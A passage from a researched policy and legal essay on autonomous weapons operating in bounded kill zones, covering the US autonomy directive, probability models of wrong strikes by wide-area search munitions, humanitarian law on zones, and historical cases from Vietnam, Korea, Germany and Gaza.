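With a reach of 100 metres and a position error of 10 metres, the margin is about 280 metres. After ten minutes of navigating by cheap inertial sensors alone, it would be over two kilometres, which is more than the radius of the circle. The sensible setting at that point is for the weapon to stop attacking. If an operator keeps the original margin because satellite navigation usually works, the village's safety depends on the enemy not jamming the signal.

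A drone that stays inside its assigned area can still be using an outdated map, as the jet was after the villagers moved to the school. If the drone has a working link, an operator can send it the new no-fire area or recall it. Without a link, it will keep treating the empty village as a no-fire area until five o'clock, and it might attack a tractor towing a long trailer past the school if the pair matches the howitzer profile.

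Jamming is also one of the main reasons to want an autonomous drone. CSIS notes that most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when electronic warfare, hills or distance cuts the link. An autonomous drone can continue without the link, but nobody can recall it while the link is down. Armies will therefore find these drones most useful where they can least count on changing a boundary after launch.

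### The American rule

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy that defines autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to break off an engagement or consult an operator if it can't finish within the intended time and area. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep to those limits. The rule also covers other constraints, such as those of the environment.

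The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A four-hour search of one quadrant and a week-long search of a province could both satisfy this rule, as long as the commander intended that area and duration and the weapon stayed within them. Other parts of the directive, or the law of war, might still rule out the longer search.

Keeping to the rule also depends on the weapon detecting that something has gone wrong. A drone that has lost its link to jamming can't consult an operator, so it can only end the engagement. If a drone is spoofed and doesn't detect it, nothing prompts it to end the engagement. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and says this does not mean seeking the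 lowest possible risk by never attacking.

How the crew uses a weapon can determine whether it counts as autonomous. The directive classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target and the crew's procedures make it likely that nothing else will be in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it scans when it switches on. The target may be a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general. So a Brimstone missile could be semi-autonomous if a crew fired it at a column they had just found, but would be autonomous, with the same software, if they fired it into a box where they merely expected tanks.

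Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. A substantial change to the software, the types of target or the intended surroundings requires a new review, so approval for open desert would not automatically cover a suburb. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from review if they target only equipment. The directive does not cover mines, although they can stay active much longer than any drone.

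Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, complains that the directive covers the development of autonomous weapons at length but gives little guidance on when, where and how to use them. He wants trained staffs to work through a checklist for each mission, and argues that sweeping restrictions would make the weapons less useful. Bode and Watts want states to agree on legally binding controls over area and duration, and to keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas. A checklist could fit the river-crossing box more closely than a treaty could, but it would let the people who most want to hit the howitzers decide the size of the box.

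The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to have been released by early December. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, although the Pentagon could have finished a new one without publishing it. The memorandum also called for yearly reviews of the directive and a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the rules may stay secret.

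The memorandum does not mention limits of area or time, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. If the new directive applies this requirement to weapons in flight, a drone that keeps operating after losing its communications link would probably not meet it.

The directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each attack. Officials have sometimes described the rules as stricter than that. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities, which most readers would take to mean that a person does approve each attack. Congress may write its own rules, since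 a Senate panel has approved some on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

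## How does the risk of a wrong strike grow with the size and duration of the zone?

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to stay within the area and time its commander intended, but lets the commander choose both. Years before the directive, US Air Force researchers had worked out how much the area matters while studying "wide-area search munitions" such as LOCAAS, a small jet-powered weapon that would have hunted vehicles by itself. Planners traditionally rated a weapon by the chance that one shot would kill its target. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) identifies Jacques and Leblanc's 1998 theory as the first formal one that also counted the chance of attacking the wrong thing.

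### One weapon, one target

*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) starts with the simplest case, in which a weapon with one warhead sweeps an area once. The area contains one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and harmless objects, such as tractors and vans, scattered at random. The weapon attacks the first object it classifies as a target.

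Call the area *A*, in square kilometres, the number of harmless objects per square kilometre *d*, and the chance of mistaking any one of them for a target *p*. Multiplying the three gives

a = p × d × A

which is the average number of mistakes the weapon would make if it could sweep the whole area without using up its warhead.

Now suppose the weapon has covered a fraction *s* of the area when it reaches the real target. To get that far, it must have passed every harmless object on the way without attacking. Cut the ground it has covered into tiny patches. Each patch carries a tiny chance of a mistake, and multiplying together the chances of getting past each one gives e^(−as), where e is about 2.718. Because the target is equally likely to be anywhere, *s* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The average of e^(−as) over that range is

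chance of reaching the real target first = (1 − e^(−a)) / a

The table is based on two harmless objects per square kilometre, a 1% chance of mistaking each one for the target, and a weapon that always recognises the real target. These inputs are illustrative, not test results.

| Area (square kilometres) | Harmless objects | a | Strikes the real target | Strikes something harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
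| 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 43% | 57% |
| 550 (the river-crossing quadrant) | 1,100 | 11 | 9% | 91% |
| 3,090 (a box of 30 by 30 nautical miles) | 6,180 | 62 | Under 2% | Over 98% |

A weapon that mistakes one in every 100 harmless objects for a target would, on average, make more than 60 such mistakes in the largest box, which contains more than 6,000 harmless objects. To make as few mistakes there as in the smallest zone, it could misidentify only about one in 12,000.

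In a small zone, the chance of a wrong strike is roughly *a*/2, because on average the weapon searches half the area before it reaches the target. Doubling the area therefore nearly doubles the risk. In a large zone, the chance of success is close to 1/*a*, so doubling the area halves the chance of success.

### When area matters less

These results assume a single target, but Jacques also works out the case of many. If there is one real target for every ten square kilometres, and the other inputs stay the same, about 83% of strikes hit a real target whether the zone covers 100 square kilometres or 3,000. Once the zone is big enough for the weapon to find something to attack, this percentage depends on the ratio of targets to harmless objects. This is why Brimstone's autonomous search made sense against columns of Soviet tanks, and why a large zone is most dangerous when targets are rare.

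The surroundings matter as much as the area. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks when a weapon searches for a Scud launcher in the desert than when it searches for a command van near a highway junction. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, is an extreme case. It lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the think tank CNAS, former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work judges CAPTOR's risk extremely low because it ignored surface ships, there was nothing civilian underwater, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. With *d* close to zero, the weapon could wait a long time without *a* rising much.

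Designers can also lower *p* with a stricter target profile, but the weapon then misses more real targets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculate this trade-off for a hypothetical weapon that could encounter 25 harmless objects on average. At the setting that hits the real target most often, the weapon hits it 53.5% of the time and hits something harmless 31.8% of the time. Capping wrong strikes at 20% reduces hits on the target to 48.3%, which seems worthwhile.

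In another of Kish and colleagues' examples, intelligence gives the target's rough position, and the weapon spirals outwards from there to ten times the typical error in that position. It hits the target 61.5% of the time without a cap, but only 5.7% of the time with a 20% cap and one fixed setting. That setting must be strict enough to keep the weapon within the cap while it searches a huge area where the target almost certainly isn't. They find that switching the seeker off partway out works much better, which amounts to searching a smaller circle.

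The mission planner or designer chooses the cap. Deveraux would vary the required certainty, with a high standard for planned zones where civilians may be present and a lower one when troops are about to be overrun.

### What a longer mission adds

A time limit on a weapon that keeps searching new ground also limits the area it can search. A drone that scans a strip 500 metres wide at 200 kilometres an hour covers 100 square kilometres in an hour.

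The longer the drone stays over a zone, the more vehicles it encounters, even if the zone stays the same size. Suppose the 25-square-kilometre zone contains a road that carries 100 harmless vehicles an hour. Over four hours, 400 vehicles join the 50 objects that were there at the start, so *a* rises from 0.5 to 4.5. If the real target is equally likely to appear at any point in that sequence, the weapon's chance of hitting it first falls from 79% to 22%.

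Information gathered before activation also goes out of date. The anti-ship Tomahawk had to search everywhere its target could have sailed since launch, a circle whose area grows with the square of the time. On land, if a scout loses sight of a howitzer moving at 30 kilometres an hour over open country, after five minutes it could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres. With the table's inputs, a weapon searching that circle has an 83% chance of hitting the howitzer before anything else. The chance falls to 50% after ten minutes and 16% after twenty. The search area would grow more slowly if the howitzer had to stay on a road, because it could go only two ways.

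The commander's estimate of *d* can also go out of date as time passes. In the river-crossing example, a noon count of the vehicles at the school would have been wrong by three o'clock because the villagers had moved there.

### Many weapons and many shots

A drone with plenty of bombs can make many wrong strikes, whereas a weapon with one warhead can make only one. The expected number for the drone is *a*, which rises in direct proportion to the number of harmless objects it meets. This is half a wrong strike in the smallest zone in the table, two in the next, then 11 and 62. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) extends the theory to vehicles with one, several or unlimited warheads.

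Sending more weapons can raise both the chance of hitting the target and the expected number of wrong strikes. Suppose ten single-shot weapons divide 100 square kilometres into ten equal strips. The weapon whose strip contains the target has a 91% chance of hitting it, up from 43% for a single weapon searching the whole area. But the other nine have no target to find, and each has an 18% chance of attacking something harmless. The expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.57 to about 1.7. Jacques measures mission success by whether the weapons destroy the target, so his results do not show this increase.

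Requiring a second weapon to confirm the target before either attacks can also reduce mistakes. If the two weapons err independently, the chance of a mistake falls from *p* to *p*², or from 1% to 0.01%. In the largest box in the table, that would raise the chance of success from under 2% to about 75%. Jacques simulated a pair that could also reject real targets. Where false attacks were common, at 0.05 per square kilometre, confirmation raised mission success from 20% to 49%. At a tenth of that rate, it reduced success slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the weapons rejected too many real targets.

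### What the model leaves out

If the second weapon runs the same software, its errors will rarely be independent of the first's. In an example from Jacques, a weapon mistakes three kinds of harmless object for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, or 10% overall. An object that one weapon has mistaken for a target probably belongs to a confusing kind, so the chance that a second weapon makes the same mistake is 14.5%. The effect can be much stronger than this. If the software always takes a certain combine harvester for a rocket launcher, the second weapon will repeat the first one's mistake every time.

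A shared flaw can leave the average number of wrong strikes unchanged while concentrating them in fewer operations. Suppose an operation uses a hundred weapons, each with a 1% chance of a wrong strike. If their errors are independent, most operations will have none, one or two. If all hundred fail together whenever they meet that harvester, and one operation in a hundred takes place where farmers use it, then 99 operations will have no wrong strikes and the other will have a hundred. The average is one per operation in both cases. With a shared flaw, a commander who has seen fifty operations without a wrong strike has learned little about the risk in a new place. The main concern in ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, is this kind of move into new places, with armed forces using modern AI in a wider range of settings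 than older, more confined weapons.

The model also counts objects rather than people, so an empty van and a full bus each count as one. It assumes that objects are scattered at random, which does not account for clusters such as a refugee column or a school yard full of cars. Gathering the same number of civilians in one place could leave the expected number of deaths unchanged but make a very large death toll more likely.

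An enemy can also add false targets on purpose, and *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) includes decoys among them. If the enemy put 20 inflatable howitzers in the smallest zone, and each had a 50% chance of fooling the weapon, the weapon's chance of hitting the real howitzer would fall from 79% to under 10%. A strike on a decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon but harms nobody. The enemy may instead put decoys in a place such as a farmyard, where a strike could harm civilians.

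### A crew in the same box

People also misidentify targets. Work cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and human operators made most of those mistakes. This figure is a share of casualties, and we can't derive an error rate from it without knowing how many objects the operators looked at and judged correctly. Nor does it show that people are worse than machines, since people chose nearly all the targets. There is no better figure for the weapons in the model. Jacques explains how flight tests could measure *p*, but he assumes the values he uses.

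A crew can check its first impression before firing, and this can matter more than how accurate that impression was. Suppose a crew mistakes one harmless vehicle in 20 for a target at first sight, five times the error rate of the weapon in the table. If it takes an independent second look before firing, its error rate falls to one in 400, a quarter of the weapon's. It can also ask the coordinator, or hold fire, as the crew over the river did with the eight lorries. A weapon can also hold fire when the match is poor, but it needs a working link to refer the decision to a person.

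A crew's second look isn't fully independent, though. Near Djakovica in 1999, NATO classed a convoy as military, and aircraft bombed it in the roughly 20 minutes before someone questioned that judgement. Crews that fly too high to see well, or believe they are about to be hit, lose much of their advantage over an autonomous weapon.

### Why LOCAAS never entered service

Work says LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong things, a fear that grew with the search area and the length of the mission. The model predicts the same pattern. Work gives the search box as 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), which is more than the rough figure of 100 square kilometres given earlier. With the table's inputs, a single weapon in that box would hit the real target 30% of the time and something harmless the other 70%. LOCAAS could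 search an even larger area when launched close to the box, because it arrived with more fuel.

Work's account has weaknesses. He left the Marine Corps in 2001 and did not return to the Pentagon until 2009, so he probably did not witness the decision. He also explains the problem by quoting the directive, which was issued in 2012, after the Air Force had dropped the weapon.

Reports from the programme's lifetime give him some support. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* called it the Air Force's top armament priority but said its future might depend on adding a person to the loop. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lockheed Martin then flew a version with an operator in the loop. It covered more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and searched for, identified and reported targets. LOCAAS still did not enter service. Work says a data link could have solved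 the problem but would have added cost and given an enemy another target.

Deveraux adds that weapons of this kind were expensive and had simple recognition software, so commanders risked wasting them. In the model, a strike on a tractor both harms the farmer and uses up a weapon meant for the howitzer, so even a commander who didn't care about the farmer would have had reason to keep the box small.

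Deveraux thinks cheap drones and better AI have since reversed that balance. Better recognition lowers *p*, but a commander who uses software ten times as accurate over ten times the area faces the same risk as before. When drones are cheap, the commander also has no reason to avoid waste, and can afford to send the ten weapons that find the howitzer more often but hit three times as many harmless things.

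## Does drawing a zone make everything inside it a target?

No, because under international humanitarian law people and objects are lawful targets based on what they are or what they are doing, and drawing a boundary around them changes neither. A commander who sends drones into a zone owes a farmer there the same protection as a pilot would. It is less clear how anyone can provide that protection in advance, before the targets have been seen. In Vietnam, Gaza and Ukraine, soldiers have nevertheless reportedly attacked people simply for being inside a zone.

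### What the law requires inside the boundary

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the three duties that matter most here, which it sets out in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons.

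Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An attack is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if it isn't directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

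An attack can be lawful even if civilians die in it. The law forbids aiming at civilians or harming them excessively, and it requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare them.

The protocol also requires that a person be treated as a civilian if there is doubt about their status, and it sets a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian use. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Somebody who hears a warning to leave and stays at home is still a civilian. A commander who orders troops to presume that anyone found in a box is hostile therefore reverses the protocol's presumption.

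### Can the ground itself be a target?

An object inside a zone may be a lawful target, depending on the test in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I. It is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature. Other objects can also qualify, and the ICRC gives the examples of a hill, a hotel temporarily housing troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

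Land can meet the test because of its location. Britain, Germany and several other states said so in declarations when they joined the protocol. The standard example is a mountain pass that enemy tanks must use. An army may shell or mine it to keep them out, even when no tank is there yet.

That still doesn't make a shepherd in the pass a target. His likely death counts as civilian harm, which the commander must reduce where feasible and weigh against the value of closing the pass. The idea also covers only limited areas. In the river-crossing example, the road and the ground next to the bridge might qualify, but the rest of the quadrant is some 550 square kilometres of farms, and it is hard to see what definite advantage an army would gain from neutralising all of them.

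Article 51(5)(a) also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives as a single one when they are in a town, a village or a similar concentration of civilians. If the enemy has a command post in the village school, ammunition in the station and a gun behind the church, a few hundred metres apart, an attacker may be able to strike each of them lawfully, but may not draw a circle around all three and shell the village. The rule covers how the attacker fires, so a headquarters can open a kill box over a town without breaking the rule, as long as each crew attacks particular objectives. A 1996 treaty extended the same ban to landmines, which are the oldest autonomous weapons.

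### Zones at sea

Navies have tried harder than armies to make a boundary change what they may lawfully attack. In both world wars Germany declared areas of sea in which its submarines would sink ships without warning. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal held that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the submarines in the second war, broke the law by ordering them to sink neutral ships in such areas. The judges didn't base his sentence on his breaches of submarine law, partly because Britain and the United States had done much the same.

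The clearest rule is in paragraph 105 of the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), under which a state cannot escape its duties under humanitarian law by establishing a zone. Legal and naval experts drafted the manual, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law published it. It isn't a treaty, but navies use it widely. Under paragraph 106, the same law applies inside and outside the zone. The zone must be no larger, and last no longer, than military necessity and proportionality strictly require, and the state must publicly announce the zone's limits.

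A zone also doesn't protect military objectives outside it. On 2 May 1982, during the Falklands War, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands, killing 323 people. A warship is a military objective wherever it is, and Britain had warned Argentina nine days earlier that it might attack threatening ships outside the zone. Critics were therefore wrong to treat the ship's position as proof that the attack was unlawful. Equally, the zone would not have made a neutral fishing boat inside it a target.

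### When does an attack by an autonomous weapon begin?

A kill box crew can apply these rules to the trucks in front of it, but an officer who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will strike hours later. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the law applies at the time of activation or at the time of the strike.

In a position paper reissued in March 2026, the ICRC says that each strike is a separate attack and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It acknowledges that others disagree. It reasons that a human being must make the legal judgement and that, by definition, no human being intervenes after activation, so the judgement must come before activation. The 1996 treaty on mines is a precedent, because several of its rules apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine, which may be months before anyone steps on it.

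The officer has to be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, even after reasonably foreseeable changes. If jets are going to bomb a road four kilometres from a village, it is foreseeable that the villagers will move.

The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if an officer activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off, or without knowing what else might set it off. It says targets should be things whose legal status will probably not change between activation and impact, which in practice means things that are military by nature. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they are using it. An hour later it may be full of people fleeing, but it will look the same to the weapon's sensors.

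Proportionality is also harder to judge, because the officer has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing where or when a strike will happen. The ICRC would let an officer judge several strikes against the advantage of the whole operation if they serve one finite plan, such as loitering munitions destroying the radars of a single air defence system. Otherwise, the advantage of each strike has to justify the harm it causes. Four howitzers in one battery might count together, but it would be a stretch to include a fifth that the drone came across three hours later on another road.

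Choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse the officer from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a piloted jet was available and its crew could have looked at the lorries first, the officer may have been obliged to send the jet.

Read literally, the standard is impossible to meet. No weapon has an error rate of zero, and neither does any crew, as the deaths in the convoy near Djakovica show. The word "foreseeable" makes the standard less strict, and the ICRC elsewhere describes a user who can be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. Even on this looser reading, the standard rules out a good deal. In the smallest zone in the search-area calculations, the weapon still had a 21% chance of hitting something harmless, which is clearly a foreseeable risk.

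### The American comparison with artillery

The United States disputes the starting point, arguing in its 2019 paper that the duties apply to "attacks" and that merely activating a weapon might not be one. Taken alone, this argument would leave a gap in the law, because the attack would begin when no person was making a decision. But in the same paper, the United States also calls for the commander to assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon, and to take precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. Both sides therefore want the commander to make a judgement before activation, but the ICRC wants it to cover each possible strike, while the United States wants something closer to an assessment of the overall risk.

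The best-known argument for relying on a boundary to meet legal requirements is in an earlier United States paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). It describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that can operate only inside an enemy military headquarters complex. The complex is a military objective, so using the weapon there would be like firing artillery at any other piece of land that qualifies as one. The weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements, because the commander made them when drawing the boundary.

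This comparison depends on the boundary of the weapon's area matching the boundary of the objective. If an army may lawfully shell the whole complex, it is hard to object to a weapon that attacks only the vehicles parked there. But a complex 300 metres on a side covers nine hectares, and the river-crossing quadrant is about 6,000 times as large. No army could lawfully shell all of that, so the permission to shell the complex doesn't simply extend to the quadrant.

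The comparison also weakens with time. A barrage may last ten minutes. If the enemy staff drives away at two o'clock and families move into the buildings for shelter, gunners who want to fire again at three have to reassess what is there. A drone that someone activated at one will carry on without that reassessment. The American paper partly accepts this point, saying that a strike on an authorised target can become "unintended" if, for example, the two sides agree a ceasefire before the weapon fires. It gives this as one reason for the Pentagon's rule that a weapon must finish within the intended time or stop.

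The 2019 paper adds a case in which the commander really doesn't know the target. A commander who expects a tank attack could block a mountain pass with anti-tank mines, which are lawful if used properly. The United States suggests that an autonomous weapon able to pick out enemy forces might be more discriminating than a minefield or a barrage, and that humanitarian law might require the commander to prefer it. A drone that recognises tanks and switches itself off after four hours would be better than a mine that stays live for months, but it might not be better than a jet whose crew can look before firing. Much of the disagreement between Washington and Geneva arises because they compare autonomous weapons with different alternatives.

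### Must a person judge each target?

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes further than the American papers. He argues that the treaty article on precautions requires an analysis but does not require human judgement at each selection of a target, and that a machine may one day do the analysis as well as a person or better. For Jensen, the right standard is the best possible application of the law, whether by a person or a machine.

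Jensen's textual argument concerns the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some delegations at the conference that wrote the protocol worried that it would put too much responsibility on junior officers, and Switzerland said it would read the phrase as covering only high commands. Most delegations wanted one provision for every level. Jensen concludes that responsibility has never belonged only to the person who pulls the trigger, and that it would extend to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon.

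He uses an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target under heavy cloud. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already approved the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment of it, yet nobody thinks the attack is unlawful for that reason.

The example isn't enough to support Jensen's argument. Ekelhof's pilot didn't examine the target, but the targeting cell had examined that particular target. The kill box crew has no targeting cell behind its choice, but it looks at the truck itself. In both cases a person judges the particular target at some point, whereas when a drone searches a box for howitzers, nobody has looked at the object it hits.

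Jensen also sets stricter requirements for the weapon itself than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that a state may not field an autonomous weapon that cannot apply distinction and proportionality, and he says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances change. A drone that matches shapes to a howitzer profile can't weigh the harm to a farmhouse against the military value of destroying the gun, and if jamming has cut its link, no operator can make that judgment either.

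This puts Jensen at odds with the American government, although both defend autonomous weapons. The government holds that the machine need not make legal assessments because people make them beforehand, while Jensen holds that people need not make them because a machine could. Each position can be coherent, but a commander can't excuse the machine on the government's grounds and people on Jensen's, because then nobody and nothing would have assessed the attack.

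### Cleaners with mops

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) answers critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He replies that rifles and bombs can't either. The principle of distinction applies to attacks, and the attacker must use a limited weapon only where its limits are acceptable.

His main example is an enemy command centre in a city, important enough for up to 20 civilian deaths to be proportionate. Between five and ten civilians work there as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen people work in the office block next door. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone will probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

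Wood argues that the attacker must choose the drone, and rejects the objection that the drone would be targeting the cleaners, whereas the bomb would kill them incidentally. On Wood's account, a drone is not an agent. It carries out a process, and only the officer attacks, directing either weapon at the command centre. If the officer may kill ten civilians with the bomb, it would be strange to forbid killing four with the drone.

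The argument is strong for that building, where four or five people survive. Its weak point is that the drone, unlike the bomb, leaves the command centre standing and shoots people one at a time because they match a profile. This makes it less obvious that the officer has directed the drone at the building rather than at the people in it. Under the ICRC's view, using such a weapon against people at all would be very hard to reconcile with the law. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands may look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoot. Wood thinks machines can recognise the standard gestures of surrender and says some already do.

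The bigger difficulty is that the comparison works for a single building but not for an area as large as the river-crossing quadrant. At the building, the drone looks good because the alternative is a lawful bomb that kills more people. For the quadrant, there is no lawful bomb to compare it with. Wood doesn't claim otherwise, and he warns that a weapon without limits of time and place could gravely endanger large areas. (Wood's article cites the proportionality rule as 51(5)(a), but that is the ban on treating separate objectives as one. Proportionality is 51(5)(b).)

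Wood and the ICRC disagree directly about some anti-tank weapons that may mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. If a commander expects such vehicles in the area, the ICRC calls the attack indiscriminate. Wood thinks it may be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available and the likely civilian harm isn't excessive. He treats the death of a digger driver as incidental harm from an attack on tanks, while the ICRC treats it as the result of an attack that nobody had properly directed at a tank. Existing treaties don't settle the question because their drafters assumed that a person would aim the weapon.

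### Borders and the right to life

The analysis so far assumes a war. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, considers guarded perimeters, where the people who cross the line are often migrants, shepherds or protesters. Human rights law usually governs the use of force there, and it is much stricter than humanitarian law, which lets soldiers shoot enemy combatants because of their status. Under human rights law, a guard may normally use lethal force only against somebody who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and must judge that person's conduct at that moment.

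Defenders of automatic sentry guns often cite the strip between North and South Korea, which has guards on both sides and is supposed to be empty. An engineer at Samsung, which built one of the guns, said that anyone who crosses the line is "automatically an enemy". Brehm points out that a few North Korean defectors and at least one South Korean civilian have crossed it.

The closest precedent is the border between East and West Germany. East Germany fixed trip-wire mines to the fence, but it also marked its exclusion zones clearly and told people to keep out. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found that the practice flagrantly infringed human rights despite these warnings, because of the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the devices and the blanket orders to border guards. The court also gave weight to the system's purpose, which was to stop almost an entire population from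 leaving.

A narrower ruling in 2006 concerned mines around a Turkish security post. A boy, Erkan Erol, had followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the post. The area had a fence and warning signs, and the villagers knew about the danger, but the mines were on their grazing land and the court found these measures clearly insufficient. Brehm infers that if nearly anything can set off a weapon, the state has to keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill, which is very difficult in practice.

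Better recognition software wouldn't solve the problem. In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, where Turkish forces had shot people who crossed the ceasefire line, the court did not accept that ignoring a warning justified lethal force. One of the dead was a demonstrator who was climbing a flagpole. A sentry gun could have correctly classified him as an unarmed man on the wrong side of the line, and firing would still have been unlawful. Brehm finds very little room for automated zones outside active fighting, though she doesn't rule out all of them. Even in wartime, guards may not open fire automatically when a prisoner crosses the "death line" around a camp, according to an official commentary on the Geneva Convention for prisoners of war.

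### Vietnam's free-fire zones

Armies at war have more latitude, and South Vietnam is the first well-documented case of how they used it. In the 1960s, South Vietnamese province chiefs formally approved areas in which American and South Vietnamese forces could fire without asking local officials about each target. The Americans called these areas free-fire zones and later "specified strike zones". Officially, the zones contained no friendly troops or civilians. Where civilians did live in them, soldiers moved them to camps or dropped leaflets telling them to leave.

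Many villagers stayed in free-fire zones or came back to them because their fields were there. In 1967 American forces emptied much of the Song Ve Valley and declared it a free-fire zone. Tiger Force, a reconnaissance platoon of the 101st Airborne Division, was among the units that patrolled it. The Toledo Blade newspaper reported in 2003 that the platoon had killed unarmed civilians over several months, and that it once fired on ten elderly farmers in a rice field, killing four. Former members said they had understood the zone to mean that they could shoot anyone they found. An Army investigation in the 1970s concluded that 18 soldiers had committed crimes, but the Army prosecuted none of them.

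Nobody knows how many people died in the zones. The best figures cover all of Operation Speedy Express, which took place in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969 and only partly in free-fire zones. The US 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, about one weapon for every 15 bodies. The division said it had captured so few weapons because it killed many of the enemy at night or from the air, and because many guerrillas carried no weapon of their own. An internal Army review in 1972 estimated that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the dead might have been civilians.

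American commanders maintained that the zones never suspended the laws of war, and their written orders did tell troops to avoid harming civilians. But the orders also described the zones as empty of civilians, and a soldier who believed that had little reason to look carefully at a figure in a rice field. Today's free-fire area, despite the similar name, removes only the need to coordinate.

### Gaza

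Israel kept Palestinians away from the Gaza fence long before the present war. Brehm cites reports from 2008 of a plan to link remote-controlled machine guns, sensors and drones into "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep. According to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, soldiers could allegedly fire at anybody who entered the no-go areas near the fence. The boundaries of these areas were not clearly marked on the Gaza side, and about 35% of Gaza's farmland was dangerous to enter.

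After Hamas and other groups broke through the fence on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli army cleared a much more thorough buffer inside Gaza, mostly between 800 and 1,500 metres deep, and demolished nearly everything in it. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of former Israeli soldiers, published testimony about it in April 2025. Some soldiers said commanders had told them to shoot to kill any adult man in the area and to drive women and children away with warning fire. Others said the rules changed with the commander. Several said Palestinians could not see where the line was. The witnesses were anonymous and could not say how many people had died. The army has said the buffer protects Israeli border towns from another attack and follows international law.

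The Netzarim corridor was a strip several kilometres wide that Israeli forces held across the middle of Gaza. In December 2024 the newspaper Haaretz quoted an officer who had served there. He said that the division's commander had designated the area a kill zone and that troops shot anyone who entered. He also said that the army had announced more than 200 militants killed, but that only ten of the dead were confirmed as known members of Hamas. This suggests that troops had often fired before anyone knew who the person was. It doesn't show that the rest were civilians, because some may have been fighters whom Israel had no record of. The army replied that its forces in the corridor followed structured procedures and orders approved at the highest ranks.

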